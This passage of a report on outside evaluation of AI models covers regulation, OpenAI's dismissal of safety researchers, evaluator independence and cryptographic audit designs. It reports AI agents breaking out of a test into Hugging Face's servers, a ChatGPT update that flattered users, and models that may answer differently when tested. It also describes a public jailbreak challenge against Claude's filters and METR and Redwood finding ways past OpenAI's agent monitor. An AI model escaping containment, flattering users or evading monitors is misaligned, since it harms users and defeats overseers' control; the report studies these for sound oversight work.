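The code is less clear about how much evaluators should be able to see. For testing teams, it mentions activations, logits and the chain of thought, but only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues think their three levels correspond to the code's three standards for appropriate practice: best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) and more innovative methods (AL3). Apollo wants the EU to settle the matter with official guidelines.

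Signing the code is voluntary. If a company refuses, as Meta did, the AI Act still requires it to evaluate models with systemic risk, but does not require outside evaluators. These duties follow the same timetable as the training-data summaries, applying from August 2025 with extra time for older models.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to examine a model itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or when it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. A company that refuses faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to publish its training-data summary. Unlike the agreements with METR, this power lets the Commission, not the company, choose the examiner. In its first formal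 requests, in August, the Commission asked companies for information, not access to their models.

American law requires much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, takes a similar approach. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies made a pledge, not legally binding, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

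### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators get much of their information from talking to employees, who may be unsure how much they can say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had carefully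 removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. They feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what information was involved.

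Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something the company has not agreed to share. OpenAI also had reason to enforce its rules, since it can't safely open its records to outsiders if individual staff decide what to pass on. Nobody outside the dispute can judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what Korbak told METR. The dispute did not end OpenAI's work with METR, which was among the four assessors OpenAI announced about five weeks later.

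The effect on other employees is the same whoever was right. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitoring system failed for two days, and a METR evaluator asks whether it has been reliable. If the engineer can't tell whether an honest answer breaks the rules, the safest reply is to refer the question to a manager. A written list of permitted topics would help, as would a promise not to punish honest answers to evaluators. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators.

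### Can an evaluator be independent of the company it studies?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

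The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can impose penalties. METR can only publish, though it has more freedom to do so than the examiners, whose findings about individual banks usually stay confidential.

The complaint about money is weaker. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and takes no fees from Anthropic, so it could survive losing the contract. But it would lose the access that makes its reports unusual, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

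More evaluators would help only if they differ. If four evaluators each independently had an even chance of noticing a fault, all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But if they use similar methods and assumptions, they will tend to miss the same faults. Goodfire at least brings different techniques to OpenAI, though Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire is a complication.

Social media research has already shown how a company can limit a study without censoring it. Meta let outside academics study its effects on the 2020 US election, paid them nothing and kept no veto over their conclusions. But its own employees handled the data, and the academics could request only analyses they knew were possible. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, called this arrangement *Independence by permission* (2023).

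One of the resulting papers found that people saw more content from untrustworthy sources when Meta replaced its usual algorithm with a chronological feed, which seemed to show that the algorithm protected users. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), who were not part of the project, pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election that reduced the reach of such sources. The earlier paper had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

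### What a crowd finds

Chosen evaluators look mainly for the dangers they expect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but none specifically measured flattery. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

Having many users also makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only when asked in Swahili about a particular combination of medicines, and one user in 100,000 asks this. A team of six evaluators would probably never try it, but about 1,000 out of 100 million users would, and some of them might notice the fault.

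Anthropic has run something close to a direct comparison of invited and open testing. In early 2025, it reported on filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. It had invited people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. It then let anyone attack a newer version, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in about a week. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

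The hours were similar, so the larger and more varied group may explain the different results. But the newer version also refused fewer harmless requests, which could have made it easier to break. Anthropic paid successful attackers in the public test and let them try openly, so none of them had to fear losing an account. Researchers who probe a company's ordinary products have no such assurance unless the company offers them a safe harbour.

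In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several new ways to get past it. ChatGPT users could not have found these weaknesses, however many tried, because the system runs only inside OpenAI.

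## Technical designs that allow checking without copying

The evaluators who found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system could do so because OpenAI gave them access and trusted them to keep its secrets. Engineers and cryptographers are developing designs that require less trust, where an outsider can check a model or dataset without being able to copy it. Some of these designs also prevent the company from copying the outsider's test.

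### What each side has to hide

Suppose a team of virologists has written 500 secret questions and wants to know how many of them a closed model can answer. The company won't hand over its weights. The virologists don't want to hand over their questions because the company might train on them, which is also why ARC Prize guards its own. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private.

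Most evaluators test closed models through the company's own API, which hides the weights from them but lets the company read every question. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but the customers can't verify this. For this reason, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back its fully private set. Even if a company doesn't want the questions, it wants to check that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits, and this monitoring reveals what they ask.

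Evaluators may also need to hide their methods, so that companies can't change a model's behaviour to pass the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk with the case of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI company wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

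Secrecy makes tests worse in other ways. After an early audit by the organisation that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Other scientists also can't judge the quality of questions they have never seen. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, which would partly address this second problem.

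### Running the test inside a secure processor

A secure processor, or trusted execution environment, runs a program in protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The virologists' test could work like this:

1. Both sides read the source code of the test program and compute its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a certificate, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint. It signs with a key that the chip's maker put there.
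3. The company checks the certificate and sends the program the key to its encrypted weights. The virologists do the same for their encrypted questions.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases one line, such as "340 of 500".

The company learns the score but not the questions, and the virologists learn nothing about the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype of this kind for Meta's Llama-3.1. The prototype publishes the certified result in a public registry, so users can later check whether they are talking to a model that passed. Miller (2026) adds in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that public logs of certificates let an auditor determine afterwards which code ran on a given day.

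Running checks in a secure environment on the processor protects both sides and slows computation far less than any other method. Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that this protection slowed an H100, a common NVIDIA AI processor, by 4 to 8 percent. On general-purpose processors, it slowed Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters by less than 10 percent. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs benchmarks on closed models in such an environment. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing secure processors in November 2026 to keep customers' prompts private.

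The main weakness is that both sides have to trust the hardware. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's own paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its protection covers. In October 2025 academic researchers published such an attack, TEE.fail. They used physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, and could then forge certificates. This is a serious risk for audits because the server would normally be in the AI company's own data centre, and the company is the party most likely to want the questions. Using a neutral data centre would avoid this risk, but the company would then have to trust the operator with its weights.

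Miller also describes a researcher who planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three, apparently including Phala, which runs only on secure processors. This shows that certificates don't make the whole service safe, though it doesn't prove that the processors failed, since a prompt can leak elsewhere in a service.

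The test program can also release too much or too little. A dishonest evaluator might hide pieces of the weights in the program's output, so the company has to read the code carefully. If the program releases only a score and the score looks odd, nobody can read the model's answers to find out why. An earlier demonstration by OpenMined could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

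### Computing on data that nobody can read

Cryptography can replace the trusted chip. With fully homomorphic encryption, the virologists encrypt each question and send it to the company, which runs its model on the encrypted text without being able to read it. The model produces an encrypted answer that only the virologists can decrypt. The secure processor gave them only a single score, but here they mark the answers themselves, so they receive 500 answers that they could train on.

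Secret sharing splits each number between servers that different organisations run. To share the number 7, for example, the virologists could send 52 to one server and −45 to the other. Neither number reveals anything on its own, but the two add up to 7. If the company splits its weights the same way, each server can add shared numbers on its own, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. The secrets are safe only as long as the servers' operators don't pool their numbers.

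*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that secret sharing and computing on encrypted data both add significant overhead, and that much of the overhead of secret sharing comes from communication. In 2023, Dong and colleagues needed about five minutes to produce one token from a secret-shared model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 500-question exam with one-letter answers would take about 42 hours. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for each question, the exam would take more than two years. In 2024, Moon and colleagues reported that an encrypted run of BERT-base, which has only about 110 million parameters, took about ten minutes for one 128-token text.

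Newer work handles larger models in an easier setting. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a client have someone else run Llama 2-70B. The client stores 179 MB instead of the 140 GB it would need to run the model itself. The setting is easier because the model's weights are already public, so the protocol doesn't have to protect them from the evaluator.

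Encryption also prevents the company's filters from reading the questions. A copier could send millions of encrypted prompts, and the company would see only how many arrived. An AI company could reasonably offer encrypted access to vetted evaluators with a limit on requests, but not to everyone. Encryption alone also doesn't show evaluators which model the company ran.

### Proving which model answered

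A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, it shows that a particular model gave a particular answer. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The virologists then send a question and receive an answer with a proof, which they check on their own computer. The check will almost certainly fail if the company used weights other than those it committed to.

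The company still reads the questions, so the proof keeps the weights secret and guards against a falsified result, but it doesn't keep the test secret. Bucknall and colleagues found that earlier proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs also assumed that the owner could see the whole audit.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a system called FlashProve in November. Its stated uses include catching a routing service that substitutes another model to save money, and checking whether companies comply with agreements to slow AI development. Later that month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a second system and compared the two. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the model's weights. The table also includes two systems that check only samples of the computation.

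| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times the time to process the prompt | about 18.8 MB per request | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the time to run the model | about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | no |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | about 8 MB | yes |
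| Lightweight proofs | Llama-2-7B | a few milliseconds | 3.4 MB | no |

The multiples for FlashProve and Sable have different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer a company gives would be very expensive with either system, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, so the 500-question exam would take less than 80 minutes even if every question reached its 1,024-token limit. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for each request of 4,096 tokens, or $32 for 500 requests.

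A more serious drawback for closed models is that each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs, enough for only 38 exams of 500 questions, would reveal them completely. Solberg therefore intends the current version for open-weight models.

By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text. This suits a multiple-choice exam, where the answer is one letter, but not a model that reasons for thousands of tokens first. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Solberg points out that a reply the company had cut short would still pass as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

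Song (2026) raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next*: such systems prove something about a modified version of the model, not the model itself. AI models normally compute with rounded decimals, so small changes in the order of steps can change the result. FlashProve and Sable convert the model to whole numbers so that every step has one exact answer, but the converted model behaves slightly differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions, and FlashProve's disagreed with its original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of text.

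A proven exam score for the converted model is still good evidence of what the original model knows. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's conversion lowered scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school maths. A company could also serve the converted model to the public, so that the tested model is the one people use. With one user at a time, Solberg's version ran slightly faster than a common compressed version of the same model, but with 32 users at once it produced tokens about a fifth more slowly.

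Song's own system leaves the served model as it is and checks randomly chosen parts of the computation, allowing for rounding. If a share s of the work is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is:

(1 − s)^k

If a company swaps the whole model, nearly all the work is wrong and a few checks are enough to detect it. Twenty checks miss the problem about once in a million times if half the work is wrong, but 82 percent of the time if only 1 percent is. At Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work without breaking the guarantee. The method therefore suits an auditor who suspects the company of using a cheaper model, but it would probably miss a few altered answers.

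*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also checks samples. The method commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove the same model's full computation. But each proof contains some of the actual weights, so this method too would gradually reveal a closed model.

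Proofs could also help auditors check how a company trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested zero-knowledge proofs of training on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for the largest. Since developers train on trillions of tokens, an auditor could realistically check only a tiny sample this way.

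### Sending the auditor's code to the data

A researcher can't use an exam to find out whether a training set contains a particular novel, or how many people asked a chatbot for help with fraud. Remote query systems are better for such questions. The owner keeps the data on its own servers and gives the researcher an invented sample in the same format. The researcher uses the sample to write a program, then submits it. If the owner approves the program, it runs on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result.

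In one pilot, outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study recommendation data at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The software runs at normal speed whatever the size of the model or dataset, so most of the burden is the time staff spend reviewing requests.

The owner can also limit what someone can learn by combining several results. Suppose a researcher asks how many users discussed a certain illness, then asks the same question about everyone except one person. The difference between the two counts reveals whether that person discussed it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. If one person can change a count by at most 1, the typical size of the noise is 1/ε. The owner chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger privacy.

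Each answer uses up part of a fixed budget. With a total budget of 1 and ε = 0.1 for each question, the researcher can ask ten questions, and each count will be off by about 10. An error of that size barely affects a count of 5,000 scams, but it would hide a count of three people who asked for help making a virus, much as Anthropic's Clio hides rare misuse.

The auditor's independence is weakest at the approval step. Bucknall and colleagues observe that OpenMined's proposed query system requires the model's owner to read and approve all audit code. The owner therefore learns what the auditor suspects and can refuse the request. It could also load an incomplete copy of the data. A regulator could appoint someone else to review the code, as the DSA allows for platforms' secure environments, but someone would still have to check that the data is complete.

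### Logprobs in limited amounts

A company that has stopped giving customers logprobs could still give them to auditors. Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could deal with the risk that logprobs expose details such as a model's width. They also suggest that software might detect the systematic requests needed to extract these details.

The company can reveal less by rounding the logprobs it shares. If the AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing to delete a customer's files, the logprob of that agreement is −9.2. If the company rounded this to −9, the auditor would know that the true probability lay between about 1 in 4,900 and 1 in 13,400. That is precise enough to show that the behaviour is rare but real, without tens of thousands of requests.

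But rounding protects the company less than it seems to. In Dong's example of the restaurant comment, the logprobs for "Positive" and "Negative" would become −5 and −6, so a copier would still learn that "Positive" was the better second choice. Rounding would also break the cheapest test for unannounced changes to a model, which depends on very small differences.

A limit on quantity works better for both sides. If a company let each vetted auditor collect logprobs for a million tokens a month, an auditor could measure the chance of a dangerous "Yes" for thousands of questions. A copier who passed the vetting would need more than 16 years to collect 200 million tokens, about one percent of the Olmo 3 dataset. Companies could offer this without new technology, because their models already compute these probabilities. The limit would be less effective against a copier who wanted only a small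 amount of data about one skill.

### Fingerprints that pass to a copy

A company can mark its model's answers instead of preventing copying. A student model trained on those answers then carries the mark. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing how often the model chooses certain tokens. Ma and colleagues include secret phrases in rewritten solutions.

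At each step, a secret key and the last two tokens divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. An older method raises the score of every green token by the same amount, however unsuitable the token is. Xu and colleagues first ask a small stand-in student model how likely it thinks each token is. They then change the score of token t in proportion to:

- q(t) × (1 − G), if t is green
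- −q(t) × G, if t is red

Here q(t) is the probability the stand-in assigns to token t, and G is the total probability it assigns to all green tokens. Suppose G is 0.6. A plausible green token with a probability of 0.5 gets a boost of 0.2, while an absurd one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0004. The method therefore gives the largest boosts to tokens that a student is likely to learn.

To test a suspect, the owner gives it many short contexts and measures how often its next token is green. An innocent model should choose green about half the time. If the suspect does so at a higher rate g across n contexts, the probability that chance would produce such a result is at most:

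p = e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

At a green rate of 52 percent, the p-value is 0.45 with 1,000 contexts, which is not statistically significant, and about 1 in 3,000 with 10,000 contexts.

In the hardest and most realistic setting, the suspect returned only text, differed from the stand-in, and had trained on answers that the testers didn't have. The method identified 55 of 100 students trained on fingerprinted answers and flagged none of 100 others. The older method identified 24. But the researchers chose the threshold for these figures after seeing the results, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. That would be too high for a sanctions list. A company could use a stricter threshold, but it would miss more copies.

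The teacher in these tests had 7 billion parameters and answered 67 percent of school maths problems correctly with the stronger fingerprint, compared with about 80 percent with a weaker one. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues expect companies to fingerprint only the answers to suspicious requests. But auditors' requests often look suspicious, so an evaluator might unknowingly score a weakened model, as with the first version of Fable 5. Copiers would also mix fingerprinted and ordinary answers, and the fingerprint fades as the fingerprinted share shrinks.

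Some methods of detecting copied models need more than the suspect model's text output. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) put a mark in a model's weights to show whether somebody is selling a stolen or modified version of it. Their test uses the suspect API's most likely tokens and the logprobs of those tokens, and they call such a check infeasible if the API returns only text. A company that removes logprobs from its own API can still test other models this way. But if the whole industry removes them, thieves can do the same without attracting attention, and owners will find it harder to prove that a model is theirs.

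### What each design can and can't settle

| Design | What stays private | What an auditor can still find out | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor | weights and questions | scores on an agreed test, including tests of the model's internals | less than 10 percent of speed, up to 70 billion parameters | pilots |
| Encrypted or secret-shared computation | weights and questions | the model's answers | minutes per token or short text in older tests; 70 billion parameters if weights are public | research |
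| Zero-knowledge proof | weights | whether a committed model gave an answer | about 70 to 95 times running the model, up to 400.7 billion parameters | prototypes |
| Remote queries | training data and conversations | counts, searches and other approved results | staff time for reviews | pilots |
| Rationed logprobs | most of what a copier wants | rates of rare answers, silent changes | very low | possible now |
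| Fingerprints | nothing, but copying leaves a trace | whether another model trained on the answers | less accurate answers | research |

If a company uses these designs only during the audit, none of them proves that the public gets the model the auditor tested. The company could run the test honestly in a secure processor and serve a different model the next day. To rule this out, its public servers would need certificates too, and users would have to be able to compare them with the one from the audit.

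These certificates would also have to cover everything around the model. Anthropic could have limited Fable 5 through its prompt without changing the weights, and a certificate that covered only the weights would have stayed valid. Song's design therefore includes hidden prompts in what the provider commits to.

Zero-knowledge proofs could cover public use without too much extra computing if auditors picked a few replies at random after users had received them. If proving a reply takes 90 times as much computing as generating it, proving one reply in a thousand would increase a company's computing by about 9 percent. The company would have to store enough information to prove any reply, which conflicts with promises to delete conversations.

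Cryptography can't show that a company has supplied all its training data. A search may correctly report that the supplied data doesn't contain a certain book when the company has left out the part that does. Cryptography also doesn't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and answers differently from how it would answer a real user. To investigate that, virologists testing the model would want to read its reasoning and try new questions as they went along, but anything more they were allowed to see could also be used by someone trying to copy the model.
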